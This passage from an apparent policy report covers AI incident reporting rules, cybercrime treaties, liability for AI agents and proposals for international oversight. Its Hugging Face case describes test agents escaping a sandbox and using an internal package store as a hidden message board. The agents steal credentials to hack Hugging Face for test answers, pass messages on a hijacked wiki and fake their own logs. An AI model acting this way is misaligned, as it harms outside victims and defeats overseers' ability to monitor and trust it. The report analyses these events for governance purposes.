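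California requires little detail in incident reports. Under the text passed by the Legislature, a report covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. Officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU can share confidential information with other countries if it first makes an agreement with them. The Paris Declaration promises early warnings but sets up no procedure for sending them.

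### One attack on a hospital

Suppose a Californian company sells an AI agent in Europe. The agent breaks into a hospital network in Portugal, copies patient records and shuts down the booking system for a day, but nobody is hurt.

Under the OECD framework, this is an incident that anyone may report voluntarily. If the company has signed the EU code, it should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. The two-day deadline for irreversible disruption probably doesn't apply, because the booking system works again the next day. Under California's law, the company must report the incident only if the agent also deceived the company. The EU's general cybersecurity rules would normally require the hospital to warn a Portuguese authority within 24 hours, but the hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

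Small changes to the facts make a large difference.

| Version of the event | OECD framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff stop the agent before it does harm | Hazard, voluntary | Only if the breach itself is serious | No |
| Records copied, bookings down for a day | Incident, voluntary | Yes | Only if the agent deceived its developer |
| A patient also dies, and a criminal customer directed the agent | Incident, voluntary | Yes | Probably not |
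| A patient also dies, and the developer had lost control of the agent | Incident, voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directed a downloaded open-weight model | Incident, voluntary | Only if the provider finds out | Probably not |

The third row is the strangest because California could receive a report about an escaped agent but none about the same agent used by a gang. A criminal who rents an agent has not tampered with its parameters, the developer has not lost control in the ordinary sense, and one death is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. If the hospital were in Kenya, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law would require anyone to warn the Kenyan government.

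### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with their usual safeguards reduced, on a difficult set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network. Agents running on these models used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and then searched for the test's answers on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

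The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and combined them with previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
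|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use Artifactory as a message board and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI's security team; Artifactory's maker hears of the flaw the next day |
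| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and the police, but not whose model it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, well within California's 15 days and the EU code's five. The serious delay was the almost eight weeks between the first observations in late May and the discovery on 20 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A shorter legal deadline would not have helped, because the reporting period would not have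 begun. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because the agents' takeover of Artifactory was a clear example, and having to explain it to an outsider could have made someone senior ask more questions before the tests resumed.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing precise technical details. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and OpenAI's Artifactory address appeared in Hugging Face's records. California does not ask for any of these details on its short form.

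When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, a problem other victims should prepare for. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

The attack may not have been legally reportable. A Californian official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. In Europe, the AI Act exempts testing before release, an exemption Küsters also cites in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. It may cover the main model, an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. It seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 with stronger safeguards. The OECD's monitor lists the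 case as an incident (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)).

Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, and has since filed a report with the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". It is also unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied, because nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

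### The PHP flaws

A warning about a software flaw can help attackers if it comes out before the fix. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually agree to an *embargo*. They tell the software's maintainers privately, the maintainers prepare a fix, and everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP's code found two critical flaws, The Next Web reported that month. The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) explains that an attacker without an account could run code on a web server even if the website's own code was secure. The PHP project planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, but details leaked on 20 October and the fixes came out the next day. Apparently, a forum user who didn't know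 about the embargo leaked the details by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

Embargoes get riskier as more people learn the secret. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 20 people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63% with 100. But if only a few people know, most of the organisations that need the fix can't prepare for it.

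It is unclear whether attackers already knew about the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from 17 October, three days before the leak. The software company Chainguard shipped fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unreliable. If attackers already knew about the flaws, Chainguard was right to protect its customers early. Otherwise, the early release gave attackers a chance to study the fixes before most websites could install them.

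The immediate damage was smaller than many people had feared. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries.

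The embargo was too short to work as planned. A small group of maintainers had known about one of the flaws two years earlier, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, and it had stayed secret for far too long. A fixed end date prevents this kind of delay. The CERT Coordination Center, an American team that handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days even if no fix exists.

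The two cases required different warnings. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed to exchange exact details privately, while millions of people running PHP servers needed a short public instruction to update.

### Lessons from aviation and emergency response teams

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction near Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and all 92 people on board died.

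The United States launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA issues warnings about urgent hazards, so people who file reports can see that their reports lead to action.

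*Computer emergency response teams* began in 1988 after a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet. They help victims and pass warnings to one another, with colour labels that show how widely each may be shared. Thailand's team, for example, published a warning about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July (ThaiCERT, 2026). The teams generally have little or no power to punish, and those that share warnings can expect useful ones in return.

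AI companies have weaker reasons to report than pilots do. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, but the July attack mostly damaged Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Anonymity also protects hundreds of thousands of pilots much better than it protects a handful of frontier developers. If California's annual summary described one escaped model, many readers could guess whose it was.

Companies have some reason to be open, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). But companies that disclose voluntarily attract scrutiny that quieter rivals avoid, so requiring disclosure would be fairer to the honest ones.

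### Protection for companies that report

If victims can use an incident report against a company in court, its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This does not protect the company from being sued.

Full immunity for companies that report AI incidents would go too far, because a company could injure people and avoid compensating them by reporting the incident. A better compromise would be to bar courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims sue on the basis of other evidence. A company that reported late would lose this protection.

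Arnold and Llerena also warn that some companies may assess risks less if only those that carry out assessments have to share the findings. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and suggest that in an emergency a company could first send a brief notice, then provide the details once it has dealt with the emergency.

### Full records of what an agent did

At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions after such incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The July attack is a good reason for such a rule, because outsiders couldn't tell from OpenAI's first summary how hard the test environment was to escape or what earlier warnings staff had seen.

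OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The organisations also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

The full records from July contained working attacks and live credentials, so publishing them immediately would have been reckless. Such records can also include private data and reveal training methods to competitors. The victim and a trusted investigator could receive the full records right away, and the public could get an edited version once the fixes are in place.

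Even complete records may be unreliable. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A sharing rule would therefore need a separate system that records what the agents do and that they can't alter.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also accepts anonymous tips.

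California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer in another role who happens to find evidence of an escaped agent, may not qualify. The law also doesn't list foreign regulators among the protected recipients. If a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her company's agent has attacked a Portuguese hospital, she can safely tell California authorities if the case meets the law's conditions, but she could be taking a serious risk by telling Portuguese or EU authorities.

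## Criminal law, evidence and policing across borders

Prosecuting the person behind an attack takes evidence that a court will accept, and much of that evidence is usually abroad. According to a European Commission document published by the Austrian Parliament, cybercrime investigations are almost always cross-border, and offenders hide in convenient jurisdictions. When offenders use AI, police often also need records from another company in yet another country.

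### One cloned voice and four countries

Suppose a retired teacher in Canada answers the phone and hears a voice that sounds like her grandson's, saying he has been arrested and needs C$40,000 for bail. The voice is a clone that a man in Brazil made on an American company's website, using a video the grandson had posted. She sends the money to an account in Vietnam.

The most urgent job is to stop the money. The teacher's bank asks the Vietnamese bank to hold the payment, and Canadian police send the same request through Interpol, the organisation that connects the world's police forces. This can work well, but not if the fraudster empties the account within an hour. In July 2024 a company in Singapore paid US$42.3 million to fraudsters with an account in Timor-Leste and noticed the fraud four days later. Within two more days, the authorities had found and held US$39 million.

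The next question is which country has *jurisdiction*, the legal power to try the case. Canada can claim it because the victim and the loss are there, and Brazil can claim it because the man acted there. Canada's Supreme Court ruled on the reverse situation in 1985, allowing prosecutors to try a man who had run a telephone fraud from Toronto against Americans. Overlapping claims are normal, and prosecutors usually resolve them by agreement.

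Meanwhile, the American company may be about to delete its records. Canadian police can use a 24-hour network of contacts to ask for *preservation*, which means the company keeps the data but doesn't yet hand it over. At this stage, countries generally can't insist on *dual criminality*, the condition that an act be a crime in both countries before one helps the other prosecute it.

To get the records, Canada normally has to send a formal request for *mutual legal assistance*. Officials in Washington check it, and a prosecutor may have to ask a judge for an order. In 2014 the committee that oversees the main cybercrime treaty found that such requests typically took 6 to 24 months. Voluntary disclosure is much faster, and American law generally lets companies give foreign police basic account details this way, but not the contents of messages.

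Suppose the records show that the customer connected through a Brazilian internet provider. Brazil requires these providers to keep connection logs for one year. If the American records take ten months to arrive, Canada has two months left to ask Brazil for the log, but if they take fourteen months, the log has probably been deleted. At the 2014 speeds, two consecutive requests would take one to four years and might still not give the police a name.

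If they identify the man, Canada can ask for his *extradition*, his transfer to Canada for trial. This requires dual criminality, which is easy to show here because Canada punishes fraud above C$5,000 with up to 14 years in prison and Brazil punishes electronic fraud with four to eight. But Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing people born Brazilian in a case like this, so Canada would have to send its evidence and ask Brazil to prosecute him.

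| Step | Main legal question | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the money in Vietnam | Will the bank or police act before a court orders it? | Hours or days |
| Choosing where to prosecute | Which countries have jurisdiction? | No fixed time; investigations can run in parallel |
| Preserving the American records | Which data, and for which investigation? | Days |
| Obtaining the records | Does the request meet American law? Is dual criminality required? | 6–24 months; less for basic account details |
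| Extradition | Is the act a crime in both countries? Is the suspect a citizen? | About two months for a contested case inside the EU; sometimes years elsewhere |
| Returning the money | Will Vietnam enforce a foreign confiscation order? | Often years |

An extradition case can last for years and still fail. In 2002, American prosecutors charged Gary McKinnon, a British man, with hacking military computers, and Britain refused to extradite him ten years later. Many police forces would never open a cross-border case over C$40,000.

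### The Budapest Convention and its unfinished upgrade

The preservation network comes from the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The parties include Canada, Brazil and the United States, but not Vietnam, China or Russia.

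Parties must make certain acts criminal, including breaking into computers, damaging data, supplying hacking tools for criminal use, computer-related fraud and child sexual abuse material. The rules on evidence, however, cover electronic evidence of any crime. They also partly solve the problem of the Brazilian log. If American officials preserving records of a communication find that a provider in another country carried it, they must quickly give Canada enough information to identify that provider. Canada could then ask Brazil within the first weeks to preserve the log.

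Legal assistance is still the slow step. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, opened for signature in 2022, is meant to shorten it. Police could ask a company in another country directly for *subscriber information*, such as a customer's name and payment details, and normally expect an answer within 30 days. The protocol also covers faster help in emergencies, joint investigation teams and testimony by video link. The Council of Europe's reason for these measures is that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision.

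The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. In November 2026, after four and a half years, it had four, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. Another 48 countries, including Canada and the United States, had signed but not ratified it. A fifth ratification would bring it into force only for the countries that had ratified it, so the teacher's case would still go through the slow process until both Canada and the United States ratified.

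The EU has moved faster on its own. Since August 2026, its authorities have been able to order many online service providers to produce data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency, even if they are based elsewhere. These powers don't help Canada, but they show how much of the delay results from policy choices.

### The UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a wider treaty in December 2024. Its text, published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), borrows heavily from the Budapest Convention but adds offences, including grooming children online, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering the proceeds of crime. Article 13 also plainly covers deceiving a person through a computer system to obtain money, whereas the Budapest fraud offence is written around tampering with data or computers and fits a scam phone call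 awkwardly.

The main attraction of the UN Cybercrime Convention is its potential reach. Vietnam has ratified it, so it could one day give Canada a legal basis for tracing and confiscating the teacher's money. On 4 December 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counted 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications needed. The other two ratifiers are Qatar and Azerbaijan. The United States has not signed. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Treaty Collection.

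| | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | 82 parties | 52 signatories, of which 4 have ratified | 96 signatories, of which 3 have ratified |
| In force | Since 2004 | No, needs 5 ratifications | No, needs 40 |
| New offences | Hacking, hacking tools, computer forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright | None | Most of the Budapest list, plus fraud by deception, grooming, intimate images and money laundering |
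| Evidence states can request | Electronic evidence of any crime | Faster access to subscriber and connection data; other stored data in emergencies | Electronic evidence of the listed offences and of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it can't apply before March 2027 and probably won't until much later. The UN's treaty against organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took effect nearly three years after it was signed. Even then, Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same, according to its declaration in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register.

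The UN treaty requires a country to act on requests for legal assistance "as soon as possible" and to take account of any deadline the requesting country suggests, but it sets no deadline of its own. Preserved data must stay available for at least 60 days, and for longer once the formal request has arrived. Canada would therefore need to send its formal request quickly, but could then wait a long time for an answer.

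### Does the wording cover AI?

Neither convention mentions AI, and for the most part neither needs to. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the UN text is technology-neutral, so an offence committed with AI is still the same offence. This works well for hacking and fraud, but leaves some gaps.

| Act | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
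|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades someone to send money | Arguably | Yes |
| A criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital | Yes | Yes |
| An agent breaks in, although nobody intended it | Probably not | Probably not |
| Someone shares a realistic AI image of the abuse of a child who doesn't exist | Yes, but countries can opt out | Yes, but countries can limit the offence to real people |
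| Someone shares a fake nude of an adult, made from an ordinary photo | No specific offence | Probably not |

The last row depends on the UN convention's definition of an intimate image as a "visual recording" of something that was private when it was recorded. A "nudification" app generates the nudity, so no private moment was recorded. The treaty therefore doesn't require countries to punish this, although they can and many do.

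It is also unclear whether a voice-cloning company is a "service provider", which the UN text defines as a business that lets users communicate or that stores or processes data for such a service or its users. A court can order any person or company in its own country to hand over stored data, whether or not it is a service provider. But the definition matters if Canada wants to order an American company that merely sells to Canadians to reveal a customer's details.

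Some governments want new AI offences, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol to the convention. According to Anjum and Abdalla, China has proposed making it a crime to spread false information intentionally using AI, while Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism and much else. The EU, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain proposes testing whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international law leaves a real gap. That test seems right. A ban on fake nudes of adults might well pass it, but a ban on AI-made falsehoods would mostly give governments a new way to prosecute their critics.

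### The dispute over human rights

Critics worry most about the four-year rule, which lets a government request electronic evidence of any crime punishable under its own law by four or more years in prison. Some governments punish criticism or homosexuality that severely. Requests can also be confidential, so the person concerned may never find out.

Defenders reply that the treaty has real safeguards. Countries must apply the investigative powers in line with their human rights obligations, and they can refuse legal assistance if the act isn't a crime under their own law or if they have substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, describe how Iran forced votes on removing human rights provisions and lost all of them. Nor does the treaty require mass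 surveillance. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes that countries need only be able to help with individual requests. (It also says that they must store traffic for at least 90 days. In the text, 90 days is the maximum for an order to preserve specified data, though a country may allow renewals.)

These replies are convincing for a request from Iran to Norway, which Norway can refuse, but much weaker for a request between two governments that both jail their critics. Dual criminality is then satisfied, and the clause on political persecution only lets a country refuse to help. Another member could complain that the two governments had broken the treaty's human rights article, but all three countries that have ratified the treaty so far have opted out of the clause that would let such a dispute go to the International Court of Justice.

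The Budapest Convention carries some of the same risk of abuse as the UN treaty, because it covers evidence of any crime. Its members have more often accepted the authority of outside human rights courts, though far from all have. The risk of abuse therefore depends as much on which countries join the UN treaty and how independent their judges are as on the treaty's wording.

### Abuse images and deepfake fraud in national law

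Dual criminality works best when countries punish the same conduct, even under different names. Pennsylvania created an offence of "digital forgery" in 2025, which covers deepfakes made to defraud people. Britain would normally charge the same conduct as ordinary fraud. Under the UN convention the two offences would match, because the test is whether the underlying conduct is a crime in both places. Deepfake fraud is therefore a fairly easy case for cooperation, but finding the offender is difficult.

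AI-made sexual abuse material is harder, because countries disagree about whether the crime requires a real child.

- In Britain, a "pseudo-photograph" that looks like a photograph of a child has counted as an indecent image since the 1990s, whether or not the child exists. In 2025 the government also proposed to punish people who possess AI tools designed to make such images.
- In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the constitution protects some sexual images made without real children. Obscene ones are still illegal to produce or distribute. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-made images, though other charges against the same man went ahead, and the government appealed.
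- Japan's child pornography law covers images of real children. Selling wholly invented ones can still break its general law on obscenity.

If British police ask for help with a man in Japan who only possesses AI-generated sexual images of invented children, Japan may be entitled to refuse. If he sold them, Japan's obscenity law might be enough to support the request. If the images show a real child's face, or if police also find abuse material involving real children on his computer, Japan would have little basis for refusing. Investigators therefore have good reason to describe the facts in a request broadly and accurately instead of citing only their own country's AI offence.

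Qatar went further when it ratified the UN convention, declaring that it isn't bound by the three articles on abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it said contradict Islamic law and its own legislation and values. Qatar may still punish the same acts under its own law, but the treaty doesn't require it to. Europol said that missing national laws had made the Danish-led operation of 2025 harder, and the UN convention allows its members to leave such gaps in place.

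### Interpol and Europol

Delegates from about 160 countries attended Interpol's General Assembly in Hong Kong, which ended on 3 December 2026. INTERPOL (2026) lists countering AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism among the Assembly's key resolutions. *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026), in China's official legal newspaper, Legal Daily, quotes Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, as saying that AI has lowered the barrier to cybercrime. He described measures including better use of Interpol's existing channels and operations against crimes that AI makes easier.

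A resolution of Interpol's General Assembly can direct the organisation's own work, but it doesn't give Interpol the power to arrest people or make a company hand over data. Members promise to carry out the Assembly's decisions only as far as their other obligations allow. Interpol's constitution also forbids it to act in political or military matters, which makes it poorly suited to dealing with hackers who work for a government.

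Another decision may matter more for the teacher. The Assembly voted unanimously to make the *Silver Notice* permanent, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). Police use this alert, which began as a trial in January 2025, to ask other countries for information about a suspect's property. It helps them find money, but confiscating it still requires a court. Eight countries and the EU have signed a separate Council of Europe treaty on seizing criminal assets, which has only just opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2026).

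Legal Daily also describes a joint counter-terrorism operation in which 11 countries used AI to process more than 100,000 images and picked out 6,000 images and 126 people linked to terrorist activity. They also reportedly found an extremist group that recruited young people online and was planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia. The case is still under investigation and the report mentions no convictions, so the 126 people are better understood as leads than as proven terrorists. In another operation, Rapidstrike, police used an AI tool from Hong Kong to help block phishing sites.

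Europol publishes its assessment of serious and organised crime every four years, most recently in March 2025. In that edition, Europol found that AI lets criminal groups automate their work, reach more victims and impersonate people convincingly, and warned that autonomous systems could one day run whole criminal networks. The assessment describes methods and trends but doesn't measure how much crime AI adds. Like Interpol, Europol can't arrest anyone, but it can compare case files from all EU countries, which is often how police discover that one group is behind many small frauds.

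### Who answers for an AI agent

If the man in Brazil tells an AI agent to phone 500 pensioners, he is guilty of fraud just as if he had phoned them himself. The law treats the agent as his tool, even though the agent chose the words and he never learned the victims' names.

Prosecution is harder when nobody intended the crime, because most offences in both conventions apply only to acts "committed intentionally" and an AI system can't be a defendant. For example, a debt-collection company, the *deployer*, might tell its agent to recover unpaid bills, and the agent might start imitating debtors' relatives without the managers intending it. If the managers learn of this and let it continue, prosecutors have a case. If they never checked, their liability depends on whether national law punishes recklessness or negligence. Since September 2025, large organisations in Britain have been liable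 for failing to prevent fraud by people who work for them. An agent probably isn't a "person" for this purpose, so the offence may not apply unless a human also committed fraud.

The same problem arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because there is no public evidence that anyone wanted a real company attacked. Under the conventions' wording, it would be hard to call the break-in a crime by any particular person, even though the same acts by a human intruder would plainly be a crime.

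Developers are the furthest from the act. The voice-cloning company would be an accomplice only if it intentionally took part, and knowing that some customers are criminals usually isn't enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that a terrorist organisation's use of Twitter's ordinary services did not make Twitter liable for the organisation's attack. Both conventions cover making or selling a program designed mainly for hacking, if the maker or seller intends it to be used for crime. That fits a tool written and sold for criminals, but not a general-purpose model, and probably not a framework written for security testing.

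*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. China's proposed protocol would partly close these gaps by making companies that provide technical support potentially liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. A developer that bans thousands of accounts for fraud knows that fraudsters use its model, so under a loose reading of that standard it could be liable for the frauds it missed. Companies would then have a reason to look less closely for fraud, or to refuse service to whole countries.

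Civil law is better suited to carelessness, because victims can claim compensation without proving intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product and make its maker liable for some harm caused by defects, even if the maker was not at fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss like the teacher's. Developers can also face separate penalties under AI laws.

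### Proving that AI was used

In the teacher's case, the prosecutor may not need to prove that the voice was a clone. Fraud requires a deception, and a convincing impression by a person would also be one. The use of AI matters if the charge is an AI-specific offence, if the law allows a longer sentence for using AI, or if investigators can trace the suspect only through the AI company's records.

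Those records are usually the best evidence. They might show that an account uploaded the grandson's video on Monday and produced the sentence about bail on Tuesday. The suspect's laptop may hold the same audio file, which investigators can check by comparing its hash with that of the company's copy. They must still establish who was using the account, because many accounts are stolen or resold.

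Without records, investigators have to infer the use of AI from the result, and the inference is often weak. The teacher probably didn't record the call. If she did, the phone network removed much of the sound that could reveal a clone. When researchers tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, the detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of accuracy for audio than they had on older test sets. If a detector flags 90% of clones and 10% of real voices, and other evidence puts the chance of a clone at 50%, a positive result raises that chance to 90%, which is useful for an investigation but too low for a conviction by itself.

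Deepfakes also let defendants claim that a real recording of their voice was cloned. The prosecution then has to show where the recording came from and who has handled it since. But some evidence is fake. In September 2025 a Californian judge threw out a lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Courts therefore have reason to consider both that a recording may be fake and that a claim of fakery may be false.

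Judges are also cautious about AI that investigators use themselves. In 2024 a Washington state court refused to admit a video that the defence in a murder trial had sharpened with AI, because forensic video experts didn't accept the method and the software had added detail that the camera hadn't recorded. The same objection could apply to a tool that picks 126 suspects out of 100,000 images. In 2025 a US judicial committee published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses, so the side using it would have to show that the method is reliable.

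Agents make the evidence problem worse, because an agent's log may be the only proof of whether the user ordered a crime or the agent went beyond its instructions. That can decide whether the user goes to prison or is never charged. Logs were faked in the Hugging Face attack, so a defence lawyer could fairly ask how the court knows that a log is genuine. No treaty requires anyone to keep a separate record that the agent can't alter.

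## Designs for an international oversight body

Police and courts deal with one case at a time and often find that nobody kept the records they need. An international oversight body could set duties in advance and check whether countries enforce them. China has helped found an intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation, but no worldwide body has the right to inspect an AI developer or a data centre.

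### What leaders asked for in autumn 2026

Finland and Norway led the most specific request by governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

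"Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The power to convene states is clearer, but the institution would rely on others' measurements to use it. For example, a company or testing institute would have to report that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks unaided before the institution could call a meeting. Governments could only talk at that meeting, because the signatories did not ask for a power to stop a release or punish anyone. The published list of signatories does not include the United States, China, Britain or France, though it remains open to other leaders.

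Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI spreads expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can be used to cause harm. One scientist and three company heads made proposals, which Xinhua summarised.

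| Speaker | Proposals | Work for an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | A common definition of incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Collecting reports and passing them on |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings | Publishing standards and running the channels |
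| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country could support, ways to assess models and verify commitments, common tests | Checking whether states keep their promises |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Full records of agents' actions after incidents, more use of open-source tools | Setting disclosure rules |

Amodei's proposal goes furthest on verification. He gives the example of a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method, so the ban would add little by itself, but it would add much more if it came with a way to verify compliance.

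The three executives also have commercial interests in the outcome. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals, and Delangue's company hosts open models. These interests are a reason to let governments write the rules. Altman supported this, telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

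Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors should not get hold of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

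The announcement doesn't mention a new institution or penalties, and the G20 has no inspectors or permanent staff. The Compact would therefore depend on national laws, as the Paris Declaration does. The G20's advantage is that the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both.

### The American and Chinese positions

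President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that worries about control are no reason to pause AI development.

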